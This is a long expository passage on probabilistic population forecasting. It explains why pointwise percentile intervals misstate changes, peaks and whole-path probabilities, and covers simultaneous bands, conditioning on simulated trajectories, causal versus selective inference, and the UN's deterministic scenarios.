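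### Changes between two dates

For a change, subtract within each row and then sort or count the differences. The percentiles at the two dates are not enough, because the spread of the difference depends on the correlation $\rho$ between them:

$$\text{SD}(Y_2 - Y_1) = \sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

Suppose a country's projected population is normally distributed, with a mean of 11.0 million and a standard deviation of 1.0 million in 2050, and a mean of 11.6 million and a standard deviation of 1.3 million in 2060. The 80 per cent intervals are 9.7 to 12.3 million and 9.9 to 13.3 million. They overlap almost completely, and a reader might conclude that growth between the two dates is only a little more likely than decline. The actual probability could be much higher:

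| Correlation between 2050 and 2060 | SD of the change, in millions | Chance of growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.64 | 64% |
| 0.95 | 0.47 | 90% |
| 0.99 | 0.34 | 96% |

A population consists largely of the same people as it did ten years earlier, so a trajectory that is high at the first date is nearly always high at the second. An overlap between the intervals for the two dates is therefore weak evidence about whether the population will grow.

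### How many paths stay inside the intervals

The UN Population Division notes on its charts that the 95 per cent probability applies "for a given year". Raftery and colleagues call their intervals "pointwise", which means the same. An 80 per cent interval drawn across the whole century nearly always contains fewer than 80 per cent of the trajectories for their full length.

An 80 per cent interval can contain at most 80 per cent of trajectories in full, because 20 per cent are outside it at any single date. The share that stays inside throughout is lower because different trajectories are outside at different dates. In the example with three paths, an interval from 8 to 10 contains two of the three values at every date, but every path leaves it at some point.

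If the years were independent, the probabilities would multiply, as *Simultaneous predictive bands for functional time series using minimum entropy sets* (2021) sets out. Only 64 per cent of paths would be inside in both of two years, and 11 per cent in all of ten. Correlation between years slows this loss. The right-hand column below gives the approximate share for a TFR with a persistence of 0.9 that already varies around a known long-run level:

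| Consecutive years | Inside throughout, independent years | Inside throughout, persistence of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 64% | 74% |
| 10 | 11% | 44% |
| 20 | 1% | 23% |
| 77 | Practically none | 0.6% |

With a persistence of 0.99, a little under 40 per cent of paths would stay inside the 80 per cent interval for all 77 years. Total population changes more slowly than fertility, so more of its trajectories remain inside. But if a country's TFR leaves its 80 per cent interval for a few years during the century, that is not evidence against the projection, because almost every simulated TFR path does the same.

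Intervals with a higher stated probability have the same problem. *Calibrated Horizon-Weighted Local Projection Designs for Markov Switchbacks* (2026), a statistical paper on how an experiment's effects change over time, finds that separate 95 per cent intervals at eight dates contain the whole curve only about 63 to 68 per cent of the time.

### Bands for whole paths

A simultaneous band is a range that contains whole trajectories with a stated probability. Perez-Diaz and colleagues describe a way to build one from a trajectory set:

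1. At each date $t$, calculate the median $m_t$ and a measure of spread $s_t$, such as the standard deviation.
2. For each trajectory, find its largest deviation from the median at any date, measured in units of that date's spread: $d_i = \max_t |y^{(i)}_t - m_t| / s_t$.
3. Sort the 2,000 values of $d_i$ and take the 80th percentile, $k$.
4. Draw the band from $m_t - k\,s_t$ to $m_t + k\,s_t$ at every date.

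A trajectory stays inside the band if its largest deviation is no more than $k$, and 80 per cent of trajectories meet that condition. The band is wider than the separate intervals. In the example with eight dates, it must extend about 2.75 standard deviations on either side, instead of 1.96, to contain 95 per cent of whole curves. An 80 per cent band over 77 independent years would have to extend 2.98 standard deviations instead of 1.28, making it more than twice as wide as the separate intervals. The band could be narrower if the years were correlated.

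Another method, described in *A prediction interval for a function-valued forecast model* (2014), removes extreme trajectories one at a time. The forecaster finds the paths that are highest or lowest at any date, deletes the most extreme of them according to some measure of distance, and repeats. For an 80 per cent band from 2,000 trajectories, the forecaster deletes 400 paths and draws the upper and lower edges of the 1,600 that remain. Two people who measure distance differently can get different bands from the same set.

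Some users need only an upper or a lower limit. *Probabilistic intraday electricity price forecasting using generative machine learning* (2025) uses an upper band that the entire price path stays below with a chosen probability. A water company that must be able to supply everyone in every year until 2060 could use the same kind of band for population. A line joining each year's 90th percentile would be too low to give a 90 per cent probability of meeting demand throughout the period, because more than one trajectory in ten rises above it at some time.

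All these bands describe the simulated paths. Perez-Diaz and colleagues point out that the bands contain the real future with the stated probability only if the model is right.

### Evidence from epidemic forecasts

The clearest demonstrations of how much percentile lines can hide come from epidemic models rather than population projections. *Fixed-time descriptive statistics underestimate extremes of epidemic curve ensembles* (Juul, Græsbøll and colleagues, 2020) opens with an imaginary island of a million people, whose epidemiologists know everything about an approaching virus except when it will arrive. They simulate many outbreaks that differ only in their starting date and summarise them with percentiles for each day. The island therefore prepares for 2,000 to 3,000 infected people at the peak, although every simulated outbreak peaks at more than 4,000. The daily percentiles are too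 low because, on any given day, most of the outbreaks have not reached their peak or are already past it.

Juul and colleagues then examined 500 simulated curves of daily hospital admissions from Denmark's COVID-19 forecasting in 2020. For each curve, they checked whether its peak was above the 75th percentile for the day it occurred. Only a quarter of all curves are above that percentile on any one day, but 67 per cent of the peaks were above it in simulations that assumed Danes would stop social distancing. The shares were 54 and 38 per cent in two other sets, based on moderate and best-case assumptions.

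Juul and colleagues instead rank whole curves and plot the most central ones in what they call a curve box plot. In one version, the computer draws 50 curves at random from the set and marks out the area between their highest and lowest values on each day. Every curve that lies entirely within this area gets a point. After 100 draws, the curves with the most points count as the most central, and the plot shows the area covered by the highest-scoring half.

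Which curves count as central depends on the ranking. The all-or-nothing rule gives no points to a curve that leaves the area for even a single day, which penalises unusual shapes. A second version gives partial credit for each day inside, and a third ranks curves by the size of their peak, which suits a hospital planner. Juul and colleagues leave open which is best. They also suggest counting curves instead of plotting them when the question is specific enough. For instance, fewer than half of the Danish curves ever reached 200 admissions in a day, and fewer than 1 per cent had at least 400 a day for 40 days running.

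Epidemic curves rise and fall within weeks, so a small shift in timing makes them cross. World population changes direction over decades, so percentile lines understate the height of its peak less than they do for epidemics. They are likely to understate peaks more for net migration than for world population, because net migration can jump from one year to the next.

### What published percentiles leave out

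Once a forecaster has thrown away the rows, the columns cannot bring them back. The three paths from the beginning can be rearranged without changing the values at any date:

| | Date 1 | Date 2 | Date 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path 1 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Path 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Path 3 | 8 | 9 | 8 |

Every percentile at every date is the same as before, but the probability that the population ever reaches 11 is now one in three, compared with 100% in the original set. Perez-Diaz and colleagues prove more generally that any set of distributions at two or more dates can be joined into paths in different ways, and that these give different probabilities for events that involve several dates.

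The percentiles do set limits. If $p_t$ is the probability of being above a threshold at date $t$, the probability of being above it at some date lies within

$$\max_t p_t \;\le\; P(\text{ever above}) \;\le\; \min\Big(1, \sum_t p_t\Big)$$

For a value of 11 in the example, each date has a probability of one third, so the limits are one third and 1, and each of the two sets of paths reaches one of them. Over a long projection the limits are often too far apart to be useful. With a probability of 5 per cent in each of 77 years, they are 5 and 100 per cent. Treating the years as independent gives 98 per cent, but that figure would apply only to a very erratic population. To get a better estimate, an analyst has to assume how the years are connected, because the published percentiles do not show this.

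Sherratt, Srivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Characterising information gains and losses when collecting multiple epidemic model outputs*, examined the loss in a working system, again for epidemics. The European COVID-19 Scenario Hub, which combines projections from several research teams, began collecting simulated trajectories instead of percentiles in mid-2022. Five teams supplied 5,920 trajectories of weekly cases or deaths in Belgium, the Netherlands and Spain, up to a year ahead. Sherratt and colleagues calculated 23 percentiles for each week from these trajectories and compared what they could learn from the percentiles and from the trajectories themselves.

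The trajectories allowed estimates of the number, size and timing of peaks, and 10 per cent of the trajectories had a higher total than the preceding year's. The weekly percentiles did not allow meaningful estimates of any of these.

Sherratt and colleagues also found a large difference in the extremes, but it came from how they combined the models, not from using percentiles. At the upper end of the 98 per cent interval, projected cases in Spain averaged 1,016 a week per 100,000 people when the researchers pooled all the trajectories, and 173 when they took the median of the models' percentiles. Taking the median discards a high value that only one model produces. When they instead used the percentiles to rebuild each model's distribution and pooled those distributions, the result was nearly identical to the pooled trajectories. Weekly percentiles were therefore good enough for the range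 of outcomes in a given week, provided that the researchers combined them properly, but not for peaks and totals.

The same division applies to population. Percentiles for each year are enough to find an interval for 2060 or the approximate chance of more than 15 million people in 2100. They are not enough to answer questions such as these:

- Will the population peak before 2100, and if so, when and at what size?
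- Will it ever pass 15 million, and how long will it stay above that level?
- How likely is it to grow between 2050 and 2060, or to lose a tenth of its people within 20 years?
- What is the 80 per cent interval for the total number of births between 2030 and 2050?
- How likely is the population to stay within a given range in every year?

A forecaster can calculate some of these answers before discarding the trajectories, as the UN did for the probability of a world peak, but users will always have questions the forecaster did not expect. For its 2001 projections, IIASA put all 2,000 simulated paths of world population online as a spreadsheet, so anyone can count the paths in which some other event occurs.

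## Conditional means and distributions: selecting trajectories that meet a condition

Someone who has the full table can also keep only the rows that meet a condition, which statisticians call conditioning. Suppose a ministry wants to know how large the population will be in 2050 if fertility stays low. It can select the trajectories on which fertility is low until then and summarise the population on those alone. The selected trajectories still differ in life expectancy and migration, so the answer is a new distribution with its own mean, median and interval.

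For a condition $C$ that $N_C$ trajectories meet, the conditional mean of an outcome $Y$ is

$$E[Y \mid C] \approx \frac{1}{N_C}\sum_{i \in C} y^{(i)}$$

Here are six invented trajectories:

| Trajectory | Average TFR to 2050 | Population in 2050, in millions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 9.6 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 9.3 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 10.7 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 9.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 11.6 |

The mean population is 9.3 million across the three trajectories with an average TFR below 1.7, and 10.7 million across the other three. The condition usually has to be a range, because hardly any trajectory will have an average TFR of exactly 1.7.

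If the conditions $C_1, C_2, \dots$ divide all the trajectories into separate groups, the law of total expectation connects the group means to the overall mean:

$$E[Y] = \sum_k P(C_k)\,E[Y \mid C_k]$$

In the example, half of 9.3 plus half of 10.7 gives 10.0 million, the mean of all six trajectories. If the boundary is 1.55 instead, the groups have two and four trajectories, with means of 9.3 and 10.35 million, and weighting these by one third and two thirds again gives 10.0 million.

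The same law holds for probabilities, because a probability is the mean of a column of ones and zeros. It does not hold for medians, as the two groups of three show: their medians are 9.3 and 10.7, which average 10.0, but the median of all six is 9.7.

### Low and high fertility worldwide

Sanderson and colleagues conditioned IIASA's 2,000 simulated world paths on fertility and life expectancy. They sorted the paths into thirds by average TFR over 2000–2050, and separately into thirds by average life expectancy, with boundaries at 68 and 71 years. This gives nine groups of roughly 222 paths each, since the simulations assume no correlation between fertility and mortality. (They put the fertility boundaries at 1.6 and 1.8 children. These figures look like a slip, because the world's TFR was about 2.7 in 2000 and the median population grows by 45 per cent by 2050. The division into thirds doesn't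 depend on them.)

Among paths with medium life expectancy, the median world population in 2050 is 7.7 billion if fertility is low (80 per cent interval 7.0 to 8.3 billion) and 10.0 billion if it is high (9.2 to 10.9 billion). The two intervals do not overlap. The median of all 2,000 paths is 8.8 billion. Life expectancy matters less than fertility. Among paths with medium fertility, the median is 8.3 billion in the group with the lowest life expectancy and 9.2 billion in the group with the highest, a difference of 0.9 billion compared with 2.3 billion for fertility.

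Fertility also changes the age structure. With medium life expectancy, people over 60 make up 25 per cent of the world population in 2050 if fertility is low, and around 19 per cent if it is high.

The width of a conditional interval shows how much uncertainty remains once the condition is met. Across all paths, the 80 per cent interval for 2050 is 3.1 billion wide. Among paths with life expectancy in the middle third and fertility in the lowest third, it is 1.3 billion wide. Among those with life expectancy also in the middle third but fertility in the highest third, it is 1.7 billion wide.

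Some forecasters had previously published probabilistic projections and then a separate set of what-if projections for policymakers. Lutz and Goldstein (2004), in *How to Deal with Uncertainty in Population Forecasting?*, argue that conditioning makes the second set unnecessary, because forecasters can use one set of trajectories to answer both kinds of question.

### Fertility and immigration in Europe

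Juha Alho had discussed conditional population forecasts in 1997, and Lutz and Scherbov (2002), in *Can Immigration Compensate for Europe's Low Fertility?*, produced them by sorting simulated paths. They used 1,000 paths for the 15 countries then in the European Union, which had 376 million inhabitants in 2000. They divided the paths into thirds by average TFR and by average yearly net migration up to 2050, and let life expectancy vary freely. The table gives the median population in 2050 in millions, with 80 per cent intervals:

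| Average TFR | Net migration below 439,000 a year | 439,000 to 668,000 | Above 668,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.53 | 324 (299–352) | 344 (321–369) | 359 (334–385) |
| 1.53 to 1.71 | 351 (327–372) | 372 (351–398) | 390 (366–412) |
| Above 1.71 | 375 (349–408) | 402 (370–435) | 418 (389–450) |

If fertility and migration are both low, even the upper end of the interval is well below the 2000 population of 376 million, so the population almost certainly shrinks. High immigration adds 35 million people to the low-fertility median, but that median is still below the 2000 level. High fertility with low immigration gives a larger population than low fertility with high immigration.

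Immigration does much less to slow ageing. Lutz and Scherbov measured ageing by the number of people aged 65 and over per person aged 15 to 64, which was 0.24 at the time. The medians for 2050 range only from 0.51, with high fertility and high immigration, to 0.62, with both low. The 80 per cent intervals within the nine groups are 0.14 to 0.22 wide, all wider than the 0.11 gap between the highest and lowest medians. Lutz and Scherbov attribute much of this width to uncertainty about how long people will live. A set of what-if projections that varied only fertility and migration would leave out that uncertainty.

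Comparing thirds has an advantage over comparing arbitrary steps, such as half a child against 400,000 migrants, because each third is equally likely under the model. But the result depends on the ranges the forecasters assumed. Lutz and Scherbov gave yearly net migration an 80 per cent range from zero to one million. If they had made it twice as wide, the thirds would have been further apart and immigration would have looked more important.

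### A forecast made ten years later

A condition can also represent what a forecaster will have learned by some future date. Suppose a government is deciding whether to raise taxes now for a retirement fund or wait ten years for better population projections. It would help to know how much better those projections are likely to be.

Sanderson and colleagues tried this with the IIASA paths, which start in 2000. They imagined a forecaster in 2010 who knows only whether world population is above or below 6.83 billion, the median of the simulations for that year. This forecaster can discard half of the paths and use the other 1,000 as a new projection with a jump-off date of 2010. The results for 2100 are:

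| World population in 2100 | All paths | Below the median in 2010 | Above the median in 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, in billions | 8.41 | 7.65 | 9.33 |
| Share of paths below 6 billion | 14.25% | 22.0% | 6.5% |
| Share of paths above 12 billion | 10.55% | 3.6% | 17.5% |
| Width of the 80% interval, in billions | 6.55 | 5.48 | 6.85 |

The two halves are the same size, so by the law of total expectation each overall share is the average of the shares in the two halves, as in (22.0 + 6.5)/2 = 14.25 per cent. This does not hold for medians. The medians of the two halves average 8.49 billion, while the overall median is 8.41 billion.

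The condition can also apply to a later date than the outcome being examined. Of the trajectories that end below 6 billion, 77 per cent (22.0/(22.0 + 6.5)) were already below the median in 2010.

Sanderson and colleagues point out that a forecaster in 2010 could easily raise the median for 2100 by 0.9 billion even if the original model from 2000 was right. Many people would conclude from such a revision that the 2000 forecast had been a mistake. But a larger population in 2010 tends to stay larger, and if high fertility caused it, there are also more young people who will have children later. In the simulations, periods of high fertility or low mortality also last for decades and tend to occur in many regions at once.

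The central forecast therefore moves a good deal, but the uncertainty around it hardly shrinks. The 80 per cent intervals for 2100 in the two halves are on average only 6 per cent narrower than the original, and the interval in the upper half is wider. The average reduction in width is larger for nearer dates, at 18 per cent for 2050 and 35 per cent for 2020.

Knowing the exact population in 2010 would not help much more. If two quantities $X$ and $Y$ are normally distributed with correlation $\rho$, learning $X$ reduces the standard deviation of $Y$ to

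$$\text{SD}(Y \mid X) = \sigma_Y\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$$

The difference between the two medians for 2100 implies a correlation of about 0.41 between world population in 2010 and in 2100, if both are roughly normally distributed. Knowing the exact population in 2010 would then narrow the interval for 2100 by about 9 per cent. The correlation would have to be 0.87 to halve the interval.

A real forecaster in 2010 would also know the current fertility and life expectancy of every region, which vary among the paths within each half. This matters mostly for the first few decades. Ten years after the jump-off date, the width of the 80 per cent interval is 6 per cent of the median in the projection from 2000, but 8 to 9 per cent in the two halves. After 90 years, the figures are 70 per cent and 72 to 73 per cent. Sanderson and colleagues also leave out anything a forecaster might learn from other sources,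 such as new policies, a new epidemic or better demographic theory.

### When few trajectories are left

Each further condition removes more trajectories. A condition that holds on a third of the UN's 2,000 trajectories leaves about 667. If the conditions are independent, two of them leave about 222, three leave 74 and four leave 25. The standard error of a conditional mean is the standard deviation within the group divided by $\sqrt{N_C}$, where $N_C$ is the number of trajectories left. With the same spread, a mean from 25 trajectories therefore has about nine times the simulation error of a mean from 2,000.

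In *Conditional Probabilistic Population Projections*, O'Neill (2003) ran into this problem when applying the method to climate scenarios. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had described several possible courses of world development, called storylines, and chosen one population projection for each. O'Neill wanted to replace each projection with a distribution by selecting the IIASA paths that fit the storyline.

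In the storyline called A2, regions stay economically and culturally apart, and fertility and mortality are high everywhere. B2 has medium fertility and mortality throughout. A1 and B1 share one set of assumptions, with low mortality everywhere, low fertility in developing regions and medium fertility in industrialised ones. Migration is medium in all four. O'Neill averaged each rate over 2000–2050 for the two groups of regions, divided the averages into thirds, and counted how many of 1,000 paths matched:

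| Storyline | Fertility matches | Fertility and life expectancy match | Migration matches too |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 and B1 | 62 | 16 | 7 |
| A2 | 268 | 80 | 32 |
| B2 | 207 | 49 | 14 |

For A2, the IPCC had used a population of 15 billion in 2100. The median of O'Neill's 32 paths is about 4 billion lower, mainly because forecasters had changed their outlook for fertility and mortality since the IPCC's source appeared. The 60 per cent interval runs from 8.5 to 12 billion, and the 95 per cent interval from 7 to 15 billion. With so few paths, the ends of the 95 per cent interval depend almost entirely on the lowest and highest paths. The 60 per cent interval is more reliable because about six paths lie beyond each end.

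O'Neill then multiplied the population paths by the IPCC's figures for emissions per person. This gave a 60 per cent interval for A2 of 18 to 27 billion tonnes of carbon a year in 2100, compared with 28 to 33 billion in the IPCC's scenarios.

Seven paths, as for A1 and B1, are too few for a useful interval of any kind. O'Neill recommends that forecasters run far more simulations if they expect people to select from them. At a rate of 7 in 1,000, leaving 500 paths would take about 71,000. A cheaper remedy, which O'Neill mentions but doesn't try, is to weight each path by how well it fits the storyline instead of keeping or discarding it. The conditional mean is then a weighted average:

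$$E[Y \mid C] \approx \frac{\sum_i w_i\,y^{(i)}}{\sum_i w_i}$$

A trajectory just outside the top third for fertility would still get some weight. This uses more of the set, but the forecaster has to decide how quickly the weights $w_i$ fall outside that third.

### Assumed correlations

A2 appears more than four times as likely as A1 and B1, with 32 matching paths against 7. This is mainly because fertility in different regions is strongly correlated in the IIASA simulations. If fertility in industrialised and developing regions varied independently, about 111 of 1,000 paths would match any given combination of thirds (high, medium or low). If the two always moved together, 333 paths would have high fertility in both, as A2 requires, and none would have medium fertility in one and low fertility in the other, as A1 and B1 require. The actual counts are 268 for A2 and 62 for A1 and B1 because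 the forecasters assumed a strong correlation. O'Neill therefore does not put much weight on the comparison.

The share of paths that meet conditions on both fertility and mortality also depends on the assumptions. The A2 storyline combines high fertility with high mortality because it assumes that the same poor conditions cause both. In the simulations, the two are independent within each region. Of 1,000 paths, 26.8 per cent meet the A2 condition for fertility and 29.7 per cent meet the condition for mortality. The product of these shares is 8.0 per cent, which matches the share of paths that meet both. If the simulations had linked high fertility to high mortality, more paths would have met both conditions.

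The UN's set has the same limitation, because the UN pairs fertility and life expectancy paths at random. Selecting the trajectories in which Nigeria's fertility falls slowly would hardly change projected life expectancy, even if slow fertility decline and slow progress in health tend to go together in reality.

### Selecting a trajectory and changing the future

Selecting trajectories with low fertility does not show what would happen if a government lowered fertility. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this difference. $E[Y \mid X = x]$ is the mean of $Y$ in the cases where $X$ equals $x$, and $E[Y \mid do(X = x)]$ is the mean of $Y$ if someone intervened to set $X$ to $x$.

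Suppose Ghana plans a programme to lower its fertility, and an analyst wants to know how it would affect West Africa's population. The analyst selects the UN trajectories in which Ghana's fertility is low. But the UN correlates the random noise in neighbouring countries' fertility, so the selected trajectories tend to have low fertility in Togo as well. A programme in Ghana alone would not necessarily change anything in Togo, so the selection overstates the programme's effect on the region.

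Selection can also exaggerate how long an effect lasts. A trajectory with low fertility in 2030 is more likely than others to have parameters that make fertility fall quickly, and it keeps those parameters until 2100. A five-year programme might have no such lasting effect.

If the ministry only wants to know what to expect if fertility turns out low, the answer should include these connections. Low fertility in Ghana would be a sign that fertility is probably low in Togo too. But the connections can mislead the ministry if it is deciding whether to act.

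Some questions can't be answered by selection. The UN's fertility model doesn't include education, so its trajectories can't be selected by level of schooling. An analyst who labelled the trajectories with the fastest fertility decline "better education" would be assuming how much education speeds up the decline, which is what the ministry wanted to find out.

### Adding education and contraception

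Daphne Liu and Adrian Raftery published a model in 2024 that adds the missing columns. Liu (2023), in *Statistical Methods for the Analysis and Prediction of Hierarchical Time Series Data*, sets it out in detail. It extends the UN's model of the fertility transition, in five-year steps:

$$f_{t+1} = f_t - g(f_t) + \beta_E\,\Delta E_t + \beta_C\,\Delta C_t + \beta_G\,\Delta G_t + \varepsilon_t$$

As before, $g(f_t)$ is the expected fall in the TFR at its current level. $\Delta E_t$, $\Delta C_t$ and $\Delta G_t$ are each a change minus the change expected without any new policy. $\Delta E_t$ is for the share of women aged 20 to 39 with at least a lower secondary education, $\Delta C_t$ for the share of women using modern contraception, and $\Delta G_t$ for GDP per person. If schooling spreads at the expected pace, $\Delta E_t$ is close to zero and the model behaves much like the UN's. Fertility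 falls faster if schooling spreads faster than expected. The coefficients may differ in sub-Saharan Africa, where earlier work by Liu and Raftery found weaker effects.

They estimated the coefficients from 1,007 five-year periods in 114 countries, all with a TFR above 2.5. To project a policy, they do not select from existing trajectories. They simulate new ones in which education and contraception follow the path the policy would produce. Their policies are two of the UN's Sustainable Development Goals for 2030, which they interpret as lower secondary education for everyone and access to family planning for everyone who wants it. For sub-Saharan Africa, the median results are:

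| Policy | TFR in 2030–2035 | Population in 2100, in billions (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No new policy | 3.83 | 3.97 (3.14–5.07) |
| Education goal only | 3.55 | 3.72 (2.89–4.74) |
| Both goals, no unmet need for contraception | 3.27 | 3.39 (2.52–4.43) |
| Both goals, modern methods meet 75% of demand | 3.38 | 3.48 (2.69–4.57) |
| The same, but ten years late | 3.46 | 3.49 (2.72–4.50) |

Meeting both goals in full lowers the median population in 2100 by 575 million. Under the less demanding version of the family planning goal, a ten-year delay adds only 17 million people. Total fertility rates converge after mid-century because the model for the period after the transition is the same under every policy, but the populations still differ because fewer girls born in the 2030s means fewer mothers later.

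For Nigeria alone, meeting the two goals lowers the median projected population in 2100 from 757 to 689 million. The intervals, 320 to 1,441 million without the goals and 287 to 1,319 million with them, overlap almost completely. The policy's effect is small compared with the uncertainty about Nigeria's population, but the overlap does not show that the effect itself is doubtful. An interval for the effect would require pairs of trajectories that use the same random draws, one with the policy and one without.

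The coefficients measure real effects of policy only if certain assumptions about causes hold. Governments that expand schooling often do other things that lower fertility, and if a model omits those things, its estimate of education's effect will include theirs. Liu diagrams which factors influence which, and if the diagram is right, the model adjusts for everything necessary. But Liu acknowledges that the diagram may omit some common causes, and that education and contraceptive use have never spread as fast as the goals for 2030 require.

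Liu tested the model on past data by fitting it to data up to 2015 and predicting the TFR of 97 countries for 2015–2020. Even when the model used the actual values of education, contraception and GDP for those years, its typical error was 0.120 children, compared with 0.122 for the UN's model, which does not use them. The UN's curve apparently already captures most of the usual influence of these factors, so the test provides little further evidence of what would happen if a policy made them change unusually fast.

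Other models give different effects for the same two goals. Liu compared three models for 72 countries, most with high fertility. Meeting the goals reduces the combined population in 2100 by 1.03 billion in Liu and Raftery's model, by 0.76 billion in a 2016 model by Guy Abel and colleagues, and by 1.88 billion in the 2020 model of the Global Burden of Disease study. Part of the difference comes from assumptions about fertility after the transition. Leontine Alkema has criticised the 2020 model's causal assumptions. The model uses the share of women's need for contraception that is met, so it cannot separate the effect of more women wanting contraception from the effect of making it easier to get.

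## How a trajectory set differs from a scenario

Liu and Raftery had to simulate new paths to study faster schooling, because a trajectory set contains only futures that its own model produces. In a deterministic scenario, by contrast, the forecaster can choose any inputs. For each country, the UN Population Division publishes thirteen such scenarios alongside the results of its 2,000 trajectories:

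| What differs from the medium scenario | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Medium |
| Fertility, by a fixed amount | High, low |
| Fertility, set to a chosen level from 2024 | Constant fertility, instant replacement |
| Births to adolescents | No births before age 18; rapid decline in births before age 20; the same decline with later recovery |
| Mortality or migration alone | Constant mortality, zero migration |
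| Several inputs | No change (constant fertility and mortality), instant replacement with zero migration, momentum |

In the instant-replacement scenario, fertility moves in 2024 to the level at which each generation of women has just enough surviving daughters to replace itself, and stays there. A country with a TFR of 1.0 would have to double it within a year. In the scenarios with a rapid decline, birth rates before age 20 fall by 20 per cent a year until there are fewer than 10 births per 1,000 women aged 15 to 19. A country that starts at 100 per 1,000 gets there in 11 years. In the version with recovery, half of the births avoided before age 20 happen ten years later.

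None of these scenarios has a probability. An instant replacement scenario shows how a population would respond if fertility jumped immediately to replacement level. Sanderson and colleagues point out that it doesn't imply such a jump is plausible.

### Splitting growth into four parts

Two scenarios that differ in one input show the effect of that input. The UN uses a chain of such comparisons to divide a country's future growth into four parts:

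$$P_{\text{med}} - P_0 = \underbrace{(P_{\text{med}} - P_{\text{zm}})}_{\text{migration}} + \underbrace{(P_{\text{zm}} - P_{\text{rzm}})}_{\text{fertility}} + \underbrace{(P_{\text{rzm}} - P_{\text{mom}})}_{\text{mortality}} + \underbrace{(P_{\text{mom}} - P_0)}_{\text{age structure}}$$

$P_0$ is the population at the start. The other terms are populations at a later date under the medium scenario (med), zero migration (zm), instant replacement with zero migration (rzm), and momentum (mom). In the momentum scenario, fertility is at replacement, death rates stay at their 2024 level and nobody migrates, so any growth comes from the ages of the people alive at the start. A young population keeps growing for decades because large groups of children have yet to become parents.

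Here is the calculation for an invented country with 10.0 million people at the start:

| Scenario | Population in 2100, in millions | Difference from the row below | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 12.0 | +1.2 | Migration |
| Zero migration | 10.8 | −1.1 | Fertility below replacement |
| Instant replacement, zero migration | 11.9 | +1.0 | Falling mortality |
| Momentum | 10.9 | +0.9 | Age structure |
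| Population at the start | 10.0 | | |

The migration part includes the migrants' descendants, so it depends on how many children they have. Suppose the instant replacement scenario with normal migration gives 13.4 million. With fertility at replacement, migration adds 1.5 million (13.4 − 11.9) instead of 1.2 million, and the fertility part becomes −1.4 million (12.0 − 13.4) instead of −1.1 million. The total is still 2.0 million. The division is exact for the order the UN chose, but another order gives somewhat different parts.

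### Half a child in every country and every year

The high and low scenarios look most like a statement of uncertainty, since they lie on either side of the medium line. From 2034 onward, they add or subtract half a child in every country. How unusual that is depends on the country. With the UN's models of 2014, the shares for late in the century are roughly:

| | Simulated TFRs within half a child of the central value |
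|---|---|
| Burkina Faso | 63% |
| Egypt | 80% |
| A country past its fertility transition | 98% |

The figure for Egypt comes from Raftery and colleagues, who found that the UN's high and low TFRs were close to the limits of their 80 per cent intervals. The 63 per cent for Burkina Faso comes from a smooth curve through the median and 80 per cent interval that Alkema and colleagues give for its TFR. The high and low scenarios would have TFRs of 2.6 and 1.6, both inside that interval.

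For countries past the fertility transition, Raftery and colleagues' estimates of persistence and noise imply a long-run standard deviation of 0.22 children per woman. Half a child is then 2.3 standard deviations, so about 98 per cent of trajectories would lie within half a child of the long-run level. That share is somewhat too high because the calculation treats the long-run level as known. Even so, a deviation of half a child, which is ordinary in Burkina Faso, is rare in a country where fertility has long been low.

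Those shares describe a single year, but in the high scenario fertility stays above the medium path throughout. In the hypothetical country whose long-run TFR is about 1.6 but uncertain, 3.4 per cent of paths are at least half a child above the expected value after 50 years. Over those 50 years, the high scenario averages 0.465 children above the medium one, rather than 0.5, because the gap is smaller in the first decade. Only about 0.35 per cent of paths have an average at least that far above the expected one. A path is therefore about ten times as likely to be as high as the high scenario in the fiftieth year as to average that high over the whole period.

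The high scenario also adds half a child in all countries at once. Suppose there are 100 equally large countries, and each has a 10 per cent chance that its average TFR over the century will be at least half a child above the medium. The chance that the average of all 100 will be that high depends on the correlation between them:

| Correlation between every pair of countries | Chance for the 100 countries together |
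|---|---|
| 0 | Practically none |
| 0.1 | 0.005% |
| 0.5 | 3.6% |
| 1 | 10% |

The high scenario is as likely for the world as for a single country only if the correlation between countries is perfect. Fosdick and Raftery estimated a correlation of 0.11 between the noise in two distant countries with TFRs below 5. With correlations that low, the high scenario is far less likely for the world than for one of its countries, even though the UN publishes both under the same name.

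For some other quantities, the range between the high and low scenarios is much too narrow. Everyone who will be 65 or older before 2089 was born before the projection begins, and the two scenarios have the same mortality and migration. They therefore give the same number of older people until then, which leaves out any uncertainty about how long people will live. The scenarios are also smooth. Lutz and Goldstein object that such variants typically leave out baby booms and busts, which produce bulges in the age structure that may matter more to a school planner than a constant difference of half a child per woman.

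*Experimental stochastic population projections for New Zealand* (2011), a working paper from the country's statistical office, compared the two methods at the national level. It found that the office's low and high scenarios indicated uncertainty poorly for some population characteristics. For others, the uncertainty they implied changed over the projection period and differed between characteristics. The main reason was that the low and high assumptions for fertility, mortality and migration did not correspond to the same probability.

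### Alho's test of the UN's range

As Sanderson and colleagues describe, Juha Alho examined in 1997 what would be needed to assign a probability to the UN's range. He first turned IIASA's deterministic 1994 world projections into a probabilistic forecast. The UN's projection for 2025 could then be treated as the same forecast, conditional on family planning programmes succeeding. Their success would remove some of the uncertainty about fertility, so a narrower range might be reasonable.

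Alho calculated that the programmes would have to cut the variance of the forecast by at least 42 per cent for the UN's high and low variants to enclose 75 per cent of the probability. Alho called this "much too high to be credible", because government attempts to influence fertility in industrialised countries had had so little effect.

The connection between the two percentages is easy to see if the distribution is normal and centred on the UN's range. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation without the programmes, $r$ the share of the variance they remove, and $h$ half the width of the range. The probability inside the range is

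$$P = 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{h}{\sigma\sqrt{1-r}}\right) - 1$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $r$ = 0.42 and $P$ = 0.75, $h$ must be about 0.88 standard deviations. If the programmes remove only 20 per cent of the variance, the same range contains 67 per cent of the probability. If they remove none, it contains 62 per cent.

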